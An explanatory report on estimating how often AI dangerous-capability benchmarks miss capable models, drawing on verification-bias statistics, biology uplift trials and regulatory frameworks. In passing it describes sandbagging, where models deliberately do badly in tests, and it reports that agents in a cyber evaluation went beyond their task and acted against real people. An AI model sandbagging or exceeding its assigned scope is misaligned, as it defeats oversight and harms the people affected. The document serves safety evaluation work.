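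Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If courts assign cases at random, the misconduct rate among the defendants this judge releases is close to the rate for all defendants. New York City had no such judge, so they extrapolated from the judges with high release rates. For AI models, the confirmatory test corresponds to release because it reveals the truth. The equivalent of a lenient judge is therefore a cautious evaluator who sends many models for confirmation.

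Suppose two teams each receive a random half of the 200 versions, and each half contains 16 with the capability. Team 1 confirms only its 20 flagged versions and finds 12 with the capability. Team 2 uses a lower trigger, confirms 60 and finds 15. Based on each team's own results, Team 1's half could contain 12 to 92 capable versions, and Team 2's could contain 15 to 55. Random assignment makes the halves alike apart from chance, so the narrower range applies to both. The whole population then has between 30 and 110 capable versions, and the original trigger's sensitivity is between 22% and 80%. Without random assignment, the sensitivity range would be 16% to 89%.

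Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that ranges of this kind are the narrowest the data allow without stronger assumptions. Team 2 tested 40 more versions than Team 1 and found 3 more with the capability, a rate of 7.5%. An analyst could get a single figure by applying that rate to all 160 unflagged versions, which gives 12 missed and a sensitivity of 67%. This is below the true sensitivity of 75% because Team 2's extra tests went to the highest-scoring unflagged versions. Adjusting for the score wouldn't help with the lowest scorers, since neither team tested any.

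To get an exact answer, Chen and colleagues must assume, roughly, that any hidden factor affecting how much the choice of decision-maker matters is unrelated to the true outcome. They think this assumption is often implausible. In an experiment with 10,459 home loan applications and ten simulated loan officers, their classifier based on ranges did better than the one based on exact formulas, even when the assumption held. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only ranges when decision-makers act on unrecorded information, and needs results to be missing at random for exact answers.

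De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest another way to fill the gap, using cases where experts consistently agree. If nearly every expert would reject a case, the analyst records it as a negative. That may be reasonable where experts have had plenty of feedback. For AI models, it would mean recording as harmless every model that all the evaluators chose not to test, when the capabilities of those models are what is in question.

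### Could developers' flag levels serve the same purpose?

AI developers also differ in how readily they flag a model, which might seem to offer a ready-made version of the two teams. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, set out what such comparisons require, and developers' flag levels fall short on each count:

- Cases must reach decision-makers at random, or nearly so. Developers mostly test their own models, so if one company confirms the capability more often than another, its models may simply be more dangerous.
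- The decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision itself. But developers also use different confirmatory tests, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another.
- For any given model, developers that test more models overall must also, on average, be more likely to test that one. This can easily fail when each company has its own benchmark.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) warn in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that comparisons between decision-makers can be highly misleading if they ignore differences in skill. In their study, radiologists diagnosing pneumonia differed in accuracy as well as in caution. They estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly set a lower bar for diagnosis because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. A developer may likewise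 have chosen a low trigger because its benchmark is poor at telling dangerous models from harmless ones.

A change of trigger within one company would be a better comparison, because the benchmark and the confirmatory test could stay the same. But companies tend to change their rules between generations of models, as Google did before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, and the later models are usually stronger. An outside institute that tests models from several companies could randomly assign the models to teams with different triggers. But an institute free to do that would learn more by giving the confirmatory test to a random sample of unflagged models.

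## Can the confirmatory test be trusted to settle the matter?

The confirmatory test can only partly be trusted to settle the matter. Every correction so far assumes that the confirmatory result is correct. But the strongest confirmatory test in biology, the laboratory uplift trial, can easily miss a moderate effect, and a different kind of trial has produced the opposite result for many of the same models. How much this distorts a benchmark's estimated accuracy depends largely on whether the benchmark and the confirmatory test misclassify the same models.

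### What the largest laboratory trial could detect

The trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest published trial of its kind. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

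The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial provided no evidence that AI raised the completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. To reach significance at the usual 5% level, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, a rate about two and a half times the internet group's. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

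Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Using the internet group's actual rate, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the models had doubled the odds, a trial like this one would have found no significant benefit nearly two times in three.

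Other results suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a Bayesian analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The developer's threshold determines whether a 1.42-fold benefit counts as the capability, and Hong and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how much help is meaningful. The trial is a fairly clear negative if the threshold is a fivefold increase in success, but it leaves the question open if the threshold is a doubling, which falls within the interval.

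Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give some idea of what a fivefold increase would mean. They asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

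### One verdict for several models

The two-by-two table requires a result for each model, but the trial produced one result for a whole group of models. Participants could use any model from the three companies and switch between them. The available models also changed during the trial, when GPT-5 was added on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

Pooling results across models can hide a strong one. Suppose one model triples a novice's chance of success, the others make no difference, and a fifth of the participants rely on the strong one. The group's success rate then rises from 6.6% to 9.2%, only a 1.4-fold increase, and a trial of this size would probably miss it. Even a significant result wouldn't have shown which model was responsible.

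Google also considered early results from this outside trial when it assessed the later Gemini 3 Pro. It called them a "useful signal", which is reasonable for supporting evidence, but they don't establish what Gemini 3 Pro itself can do.

A negative result can also go out of date quickly if it came from mistakes that newer models don't make. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The researchers examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see why so few people in the AI group had completed the DNA assembly task.

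In the original analysis, 56 people in that group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12/29), not 21% (12/56).

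The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed were more cautious. When they had learned the 2025 results, their median forecast was a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, though they did not have the reanalysis.

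### Similar models, a different answer

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to AI models and others only to the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which the laboratory participants could also use.

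| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 | 4.16 |
| Significant benefit? | No | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

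The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants without a science background took turns working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Some participants found benchmark questions online. On one benchmark, a long virology problem, people with AI scored slightly lower than those without (53% against 58%), possibly because everyone had received the key research paper. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they probably don't account for a gain on seven of the eight benchmarks.

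The overlap in questions is a bigger problem for checking a benchmark. Zhang's team drew on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers also use as proxies. A developer that checked this benchmark against a trial built from the same questions would be partly comparing the benchmark with itself, which medical statisticians call incorporation bias. A model that gives meaningful help only with hands-on laboratory work could fail both the benchmark and the trial, and the developer would count the benchmark's negative result as correct.

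The gap between the two studies partly reflects how much worse novices perform with a model than the model does alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

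Both studies may be right, because they measured different abilities. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. She explains that the whole path is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. A developer therefore has to decide which ability its threshold refers to before choosing the confirmatory test. If the concern is a novice working alone in a laboratory, the laboratory trial is much more relevant. Neither study tested trained biologists using AI, and they might get more out of the same models.

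### How mistakes in the confirmatory test change the figures

Suppose the developer runs the confirmatory test on all 200 versions, which removes verification bias, but the test misses half of the capable versions at random.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

Estimated sensitivity is still correct at 75% (12/16), because the test misses the same share of capable versions in each row. Specificity falls from 90.5% to 85% (156/184), because 12 versions that the benchmark rightly flagged now count as false alarms. The positive predictive value falls from 60% to 30%, and the negative predictive value rises from 95% to 97.5%. The test's misses therefore distort both predictive values, which verification bias can leave intact.

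The Begg–Greenes correction doesn't help with this, because it extends the confirmatory results, including any mistakes, to the untested versions. The correction also becomes less precise, since a random sample of 20 unflagged versions now has a 58% chance of containing no confirmed version, up from 33% with a perfect test.

However, the errors may not be random. This table compares four possibilities. In the first three, the confirmatory test misses 16 of the 32 capable versions.

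| Mistakes in the confirmatory test | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90.5% |
| Misses 12 of 24 flagged and 4 of 8 unflagged capable versions | 75% | 85% |
| Misses 10 of 24 flagged and 6 of 8 unflagged | 87.5% | 86% |
| Misses 14 of 24 flagged and 2 of 8 unflagged | 62.5% | 84% |
| Misses none, but wrongly confirms 5% of harmless versions | 61% | 90.5% |

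When the confirmatory test tends to miss the same versions as the benchmark, the benchmark's sensitivity looks higher than it is. This could happen if neither the benchmark's testers nor the trial's participants know how to get a particular model to perform at its best, or if a model deliberately does badly whenever it is tested, known as sandbagging.

A model might also show the opposite pattern, scoring very well on written questions and being of real use to a skilled attacker but giving novices advice they can't follow. If evaluators count only the novice trial, they will record the benchmark's correct flag as a false alarm. Enough such cases would make the benchmark look less sensitive than it is.

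In the bottom row, a few false confirmations lower estimated sensitivity by 14 percentage points, even though the confirmatory test finds every capable version. Most unflagged versions are harmless, so wrongly confirming 5% of them adds about 8 apparent misses to the 8 real ones.

Judging one model and judging the benchmark can require different cut-offs for the trial. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a commentary that covers both February studies, argues that a false negative in biorisk is vastly worse than a false positive. A conventional significance test guards more against false positives. It limits them to 5%, while the laboratory trial would have missed a doubling of the odds 64% of the time. A developer deciding about a single model could sensibly accept weaker evidence of danger. But if that meant wrongly confirming 20% of harmless versions, the benchmark's estimated sensitivity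 would fall to 41%, even if the trial missed no dangerous ones. The developer should keep the trial's estimates as well as its yes-or-no decision, so that an analyst can apply a different cut-off when judging the benchmark.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

If the developer knows how often the confirmatory test makes each kind of mistake, it can correct each row of the table:

- true capability rate = (share confirmed − false-confirmation rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-confirmation rate)

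A trial that detects 73% of capable versions and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones would, on average, confirm 8.4% of the unflagged versions. The formula then gives (8.4 − 5) ÷ (73 − 5), or 5%, which is the correct share of capable versions in that group. It also gives the correct share for the flagged versions, 60%.

The formula is unreliable in small samples. If the developer tests 20 unflagged versions and confirms one, the estimated rate is zero. If it confirms none, the estimate is −7%, which is impossible. The error rates are also hard to know. The 73% detection rate from Hong and colleagues applies to models that triple the odds of success, and the developer doesn't know how large an effect each capable model has. The developer could learn something about a trial's detection rate by adding a third group that gets help from a human expert. If that group did no better than the internet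 group, a negative result for an AI model would be little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Statisticians sometimes use a latent class model when no test is perfect. It treats each version's true status as unknown and estimates it together with the accuracy of every test, based on how often the tests agree. One benchmark and one trial don't provide enough information for this. The table of their results has three independent counts, since the fourth follows from the total of 200, but the model has five unknowns: the share of capable versions, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

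The counts in the first table of the previous section on mistakes could have come from a trial that missed half of 32 capable versions. They could also have come from a perfect trial if only 16 versions had the capability and the benchmark raised 28 false alarms. The developer can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

A third test gives as many independent counts as unknowns, seven of each. But the standard model also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given a version's true status. This assumption is doubtful here for the same reason as the similar one in capture–recapture. If two written benchmarks share blind spots, the analysis will tend to treat their agreement as accuracy and the laboratory trial's disagreement as error. The estimated "capability" would then be closer to skill at written questions than to usefulness in a laboratory.

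Analysts can allow for shared mistakes, but doing so adds unknowns, so they need further tests or outside information about the error rates. With only 32 capable versions among 200, the estimates would be rough in any case.

### Lighter checks for unflagged models

A developer might run trials only on flagged models and ask experts to review the rest. In the earlier example of differential verification, a short review made the benchmark look more sensitive than it was because the review overlooked most of the versions the benchmark had missed. Experts can also judge a model to be more dangerous than it is.

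In forecasts of the laboratory trial, the median respondent expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it, a large benefit that the trial did not find. Parry and colleagues found that virologists were furthest from the result, with median predictions of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters with strong track records came closest, at 8% and 16%. Predicting a result is harder than reviewing what a model produced, but these errors suggest that subject knowledge alone doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how much a model will help novices.

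Suppose flagged versions go to a trial that misses half of the 24 capable ones, while unflagged versions go to a panel that identifies all 8 capable ones but also wrongly confirms 8 harmless ones. The developer then records 12 capable versions among the flagged and 16 among the unflagged. Estimated sensitivity is 12/28, or 43%, when the true figure is 75%. A stricter panel could instead make the estimate too high, so an analyst can't assume that lighter checks on unflagged versions always overstate the benchmark's sensitivity.

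### Incidents as follow-up evidence

The easiest follow-up is to release an unflagged model and see whether anyone does harm with it. In the invented population, a developer that recorded every unflagged version as harmless after a year with no observed harm would report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. The specificity is almost exactly right, so the table would look more believable than one based on confirming only the flagged versions.

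A year without an incident is very weak evidence that a model lacks biological capability, because attacks are so rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources. Even with a capable model, an attacker would have to obtain materials and get through several practical stages. If each of the 8 missed versions had a 2% chance per year of causing an incident that investigators traced back to it, the chance of a year with no such incident would be 85%. For a single unflagged version, a year without an incident would lower the chance that it has the capability only from 5% to 4.9%.

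Cyberattacks are more common, so the developer could learn more from a lack of incidents. If a capable version had a 50% chance of causing a traceable incident within a year, a year without one would reduce the 5% to 2.6%. But this depends on whether investigators can identify which model an attacker used.

Safeguards make the absence of incidents harder to interpret, because a developer that blocks dangerous requests may see no incidents even if the model has the capability. Safeguards don't always work, though. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, RAND found that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. The developer of such a model also can't see what people do with it on their own computers, so it has even less reason to treat an absence of known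 incidents as a negative result.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative, but argues that this shouldn't end the inquiry. The finding covers only agents acting alone, and a model could greatly help a human attacker without ever starting such a project itself.

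An incident can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one, because a single well-documented case could show that an unflagged model had the capability all along. To count the model as missed, investigators would need a benchmark score from before the incident that fell below the trigger, and they would have to show that the model's help reached the capability threshold. Otherwise, the model might have been flagged, or it might have done something harmful but not difficult.

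*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that went beyond their assigned task during a cyber evaluation and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work. The unsafe behaviour is a serious finding, but it doesn't by itself show that a benchmark had scored a capable model too low.

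## Is it necessary to test unflagged models at all?

Testing unflagged models is sometimes unnecessary. If a developer's strongest model clearly lacks a capability, and the others are weaker in every relevant way, testing the strongest model can be enough. This reasoning fails once the strongest model has the capability. It is also unreliable for models with unusual strengths, or with better tools than the tested model had.

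### The case against testing

Suppose that capability runs along a single scale, the benchmark ranks models correctly on it, and none of the 200 versions reaches the capability threshold. If a developer runs the confirmatory test on the highest scorer and gets a negative result, it then knows that the other 199 lack the capability too, because they are less capable than the one it tested. METR put the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial at $1.9 million. At that price, testing the 160 unflagged versions separately would cost about $300 million. It would also occupy scarce staff who could be examining more dangerous models.

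Developers also set flag levels low on purpose. Google wants an alert while a model is still below the capability threshold, so a dangerous model would escape notice only if it scored far below its true ability. On this view, a developer can decide whether to release a particular model without knowing the benchmark's exact sensitivity, though that figure may interest researchers.

### Rules that let weaker models inherit a result

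A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing their numbers less precisely). If the parent model did not cross a High threshold, these models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The exemption applies to safety measures, not to testing itself. In 2025, OpenAI determined that its o3 model did not reach High in any of the three areas it tracks, so a small model distilled from o3 would have qualified for this exemption.

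The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The default is strict. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same code, a company must assess a model fully before putting it on the market. It must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, but it can skip that step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, three conditions apply:

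- The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards gives reason to expect a material increase in risk, and neither does anything else.

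The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed a full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, unless it was already on the market when the Commission published the code in July 2025. The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

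The exemption mostly reduces outside scrutiny. For a qualifying model, the company does not have to give independent evaluators free access after release. It can also stop sending the AI Office six-monthly updates if the model qualifies on every risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company does not have to publish summaries of its reports. A talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to Sonnet and rely on the same demonstration.

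These conditions are careful, but they don't require a negative confirmatory test. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had one. And a model with the dangerous capability can still pass a full assessment if good safeguards make its risks acceptable.

### Does capability run along one scale?

General ability only roughly predicts performance on specific tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two tests of academic knowledge into a general score and compared it with models' success on 40 multi-step retail tasks. Across 20 models, the rank correlation was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means two lists have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the general score would put about 71% of pairs of models in the right order. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave about one pair in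 seven in the wrong order, though most of those pairs would have similar scores.

On the same study's benchmark of harmful tasks, o3-mini met 23% of the grading criteria and Mistral-Nemo met 65%, even though o3-mini had the highest score on a hard science test and Mistral-Nemo had the lowest. That gap may largely reflect how often each model refused, so it is weak evidence about what the models could do without refusals. OpenAI avoids this problem by testing for dangerous capabilities with versions of its models that almost never refuse.

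Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures among their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A developer that has run confirmatory tests on only a handful of models can't learn much from the correlation between their screening scores and their test results.

Dangerous abilities don't all improve together either. Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the ones for weapons or AI research. The European code allows for this by comparing models one risk at a time. But abilities can also differ within a single area, as Gemini 3 Pro's uneven results on DNA cloning and virology suggest.

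Specialised models are another exception. A developer that tested only its strongest general-purpose model could miss a specialised one that was better at finding security flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised coding model released earlier. The example doesn't show that Codex was weaker overall than OpenAI's other models at the time.

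Some benchmarks don't cover the relevant dangers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European code. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

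Two models could therefore tie on all six benchmarks and still differ greatly in these abilities. However, the six did not include coding and mathematics benchmarks, which might help predict ability in AI development. A benchmark can predict an ability it doesn't test directly, but the developer would need confirmatory results to know how well. The Commission's text of July 2025 doesn't specify what the comparison benchmarks must measure. The Future of Life Institute's edition requires them to cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk, which is much safer.

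### Why a good ranking may not be enough

A benchmark can rank models very well and still miss many dangerous ones. Return to the original threshold, which 32 of the 200 versions reach, and suppose that the benchmark ranks them like this:

| Rank by score | Flagged? | Has the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | Yes | Yes |
| 25–40 | Yes | No |
| 41–48 | No | Yes |
| 49–200 | No | No |

A randomly chosen capable version outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 97.6% of the time, yet the benchmark misses a quarter of the capable versions. Among the flagged versions, every capable one outscored every harmless one, so a developer that relied on this pattern would conclude that no version below rank 24 was dangerous.

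If any harmless flagged version outscores a capable flagged one, though, the benchmark doesn't rank models perfectly, and the developer can check this without running more tests.

Setting a low flag level helps catch near misses. In this example, flagging eight more versions would catch every version that was missed. But a slightly lower flag level does little to catch a model whose benchmark score is far below its real ability, such as one with an unusual skill that none of the questions test.

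### Better tools and hidden ability

A negative result applies to a model as the evaluators tested it, with the tools and prompting they used. OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do. The European code lists further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use as reasons to reassess a model.

Suppose a model needs 100 points of real ability to count as dangerous. The strongest model reaches 80 and a weaker one reaches 70. A new tool then raises the weaker model by 35 points to 105, but the developer would still believe that the strongest model's old negative result covered it. Retesting the strongest model with the same tool would reveal the problem. A negative result for one model is therefore reliable for a weaker model only while the weaker model has no advantage that the tested one lacked.

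Models that deliberately do badly in tests can undermine the argument. If the strongest model underperforms in the confirmatory test, the developer applies a false negative to every weaker model. If another model underperforms on the benchmark, the developer ranks it too low and wrongly assumes that the strongest model's result covers it. If OpenAI finds this behaviour, it plans either to use testing methods that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The European code requires companies to minimise the risk of such underperformance, including on the benchmarks they use to compare a new model with a reference model.

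### When the strongest model has the capability

A negative result for the strongest model also applies to weaker models, but a positive result may not. If the strongest model can break into a well-defended network, a weaker one may or may not be able to, so the developer has to find out which weaker models can. OpenAI is now in this position in cybersecurity, since it announced in its *Safety overview* of September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

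If the benchmark ranked versions perfectly and the confirmatory test were always correct, the developer could find the boundary among 200 versions in at most eight tests. It would test the version in the middle of the ranking, then the middle of whichever half contained the boundary, and so on. But with the imperfect ranking in the table above, the search would stop at rank 24 without testing the capable versions at ranks 41 to 48.

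The developer could instead apply the strongest model's safeguards to weaker models. If every model has safeguards strong enough for the most dangerous one, the developer doesn't need to know which of the others have the capability. For example, OpenAI's framework doesn't apply to a new release if an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. The example of Opus and Sonnet works the same way.

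This can be an inexpensive solution, but users of harmless models may face needless refusals. It also doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Deciding without knowing the benchmark's sensitivity

A developer that releases an AI model because of its low score is relying on the benchmark's sensitivity, even if the developer has never estimated that sensitivity. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) show how much sensitivity can matter. They accept much of the case against testing unflagged AI models. Their mathematical model has a single scale of danger, from 0 to 10, and tests that never raise false alarms, but a test can still miss an ability that the AI model has.

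The developer takes the highest level of danger that any test detects as its estimate. The detection rate describes how good the tests are at each level. If the rate is constant above the danger threshold, then:

- chance of missing a dangerous model = e^(−detection rate × distance above the threshold)

If the detection rate varies, the formula uses the area under the rate's curve between the threshold and the model's true level instead of the product. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and compare better and worse sets of tests, including some that become much weaker above level 6. This table applies their formula to detection rates that match their published results.

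| Detection rate | Missed at level 6 | Missed at level 7 | Missed at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 14% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 14% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 61% | 55% | 41% |

Sensitivity therefore depends on which dangerous models a developer has. A set of tests that catches 92% of models at level 10 may catch only 39% of those at level 6. The formula also supports setting flag levels low. With a constant detection rate of 0.5, flagging models at level 4 instead of 5 would reduce the share missed at level 6 from 61% to 37%. At a rate of only 0.1, the same change would help much less.

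These differences can affect a decision about a single model. Suppose that 16% of models have the capability and the benchmark's specificity is 90.5%, as in the invented population. If the benchmark misses 8% of capable models, an unflagged model has a 1.7% chance of having the capability. If it misses 41%, the chance is 7.9%. A developer might reasonably release the model without extra safeguards in the first case but not in the second, even though the model's benchmark score would be the same in both.

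The percentages in the table are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues caution that the detection rates of real evaluations are hard to infer. Evaluators usually combine several sets of tests, false alarms do happen, and the share of dangerous models missed can change as models improve. Bova and colleagues recommend experiments to check how well each test is calibrated. One way to do that is to run confirmatory tests on some low-scoring models.

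### When each side is right

Leaving weaker models untested is easiest to justify when they are compressed or distilled copies of a model that fell well short of the threshold in a good confirmatory test. Such copies are unlikely to outperform the original model unless they have specialised training or better tools. Further tests may also be pointless when every model will get the same strong safeguards whatever the result.

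The case for testing unflagged models is much stronger when the top model has the capability or came close to it, and the developer wants to release other models with weaker safeguards because they scored low. It is also stronger for specialised models and for models with tools that the top model never had. Testing these models first would be a sensible way to look for danger. But they aren't typical of unflagged models, so the developer would also need to test a random sample of ordinary low scorers to estimate the benchmark's sensitivity.

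## How many unflagged models would have to be tested?

A developer would have to test 101 of the 160 unflagged versions, and find the capability in none of them, to show with 95% confidence that its benchmark has a sensitivity of at least 92%. Showing that sensitivity is at least 75% would take 45 negative tests. Choosing the versions by score makes each test somewhat more informative, but no design can make up for having so few missed models to find.

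### Simple random sampling

If tests on a random sample of *n* unflagged models find none with the capability, the share of all unflagged models that have it is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have more than 30 cases. The upper limit is the rate at which *n* negatives in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − rate)^*n* = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/*n*, so after 60 negative tests the rate could still be as high as about 5%.

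The rule assumes an endless supply of models. On a list of 160, every negative test also shortens the list of versions that could still be dangerous, so the developer needs fewer tests. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If *d* versions on the list are missed ones, then:

- chance that *n* tests find none of them = C(160 − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(160, *n*)

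Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three missed versions and 101 tests, this is the chance that all three are among the 59 untested versions: 59/160 × 58/159 × 57/158, or 4.9%. With 100 tests it is 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff. So 101 negative tests rule out three or more missed versions. Since 24 flagged versions have the capability and at most two were missed, sensitivity is at least 24/26, or 92%. The rule of three would have required 160 tests, the entire list.

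| Tests, all negative | Most versions that could still be missed | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 55% |
| 45 | 8 | 75% |
| 72 | 4 | 86% |
| 101 | 2 | 92% |
| 124 | 1 | 96% |
| 152 | 0 | 100% |

These limits are one-sided. The earlier limit of 25 missed versions after 20 negative tests came from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Plant-health inspectors use the same calculation on shipments. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) gives a sample size of 105 for a lot of 200 units to be 95% sure of finding at least one of 4 infested units. It also warns against always sampling a fixed percentage. Testing 10% of unflagged models would give a 58% chance of finding at least one missed version if 8 of 160 had the capability, but a chance of over 99.9% if 80 of 1,600 did.

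The figures in the table apply only if every test is negative. In the invented population, where 8 versions are missed, the chance that 101 tests would all be negative is about 1 in 4,000. The developer would more likely find about five missed versions and estimate sensitivity at 75%, with a 95% range of 63% to 83%. That range is much narrower than the 39% to 96% from 20 tests that find one missed version, but it requires five times as many tests.

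This makes it hard to choose the sample size in advance. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends a random sample of test-negative patients large enough to include an adequate number of false negatives, but says the right size may be difficult to determine when designing a study. Finding 5 of the 8 missed versions would take 89 random tests on average. If only 4 versions were missed, finding 3 of them would take an average of 97.

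If the confirmatory test is unreliable, even more unflagged models must be tested. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes an extension of the hypergeometric method to imperfect tests. If the confirmatory test detected only half of the capable versions, 101 negative results would rule out eight or more missed versions, rather than the three or more that a perfect test would rule out.

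### Dividing the tests between flagged and unflagged models

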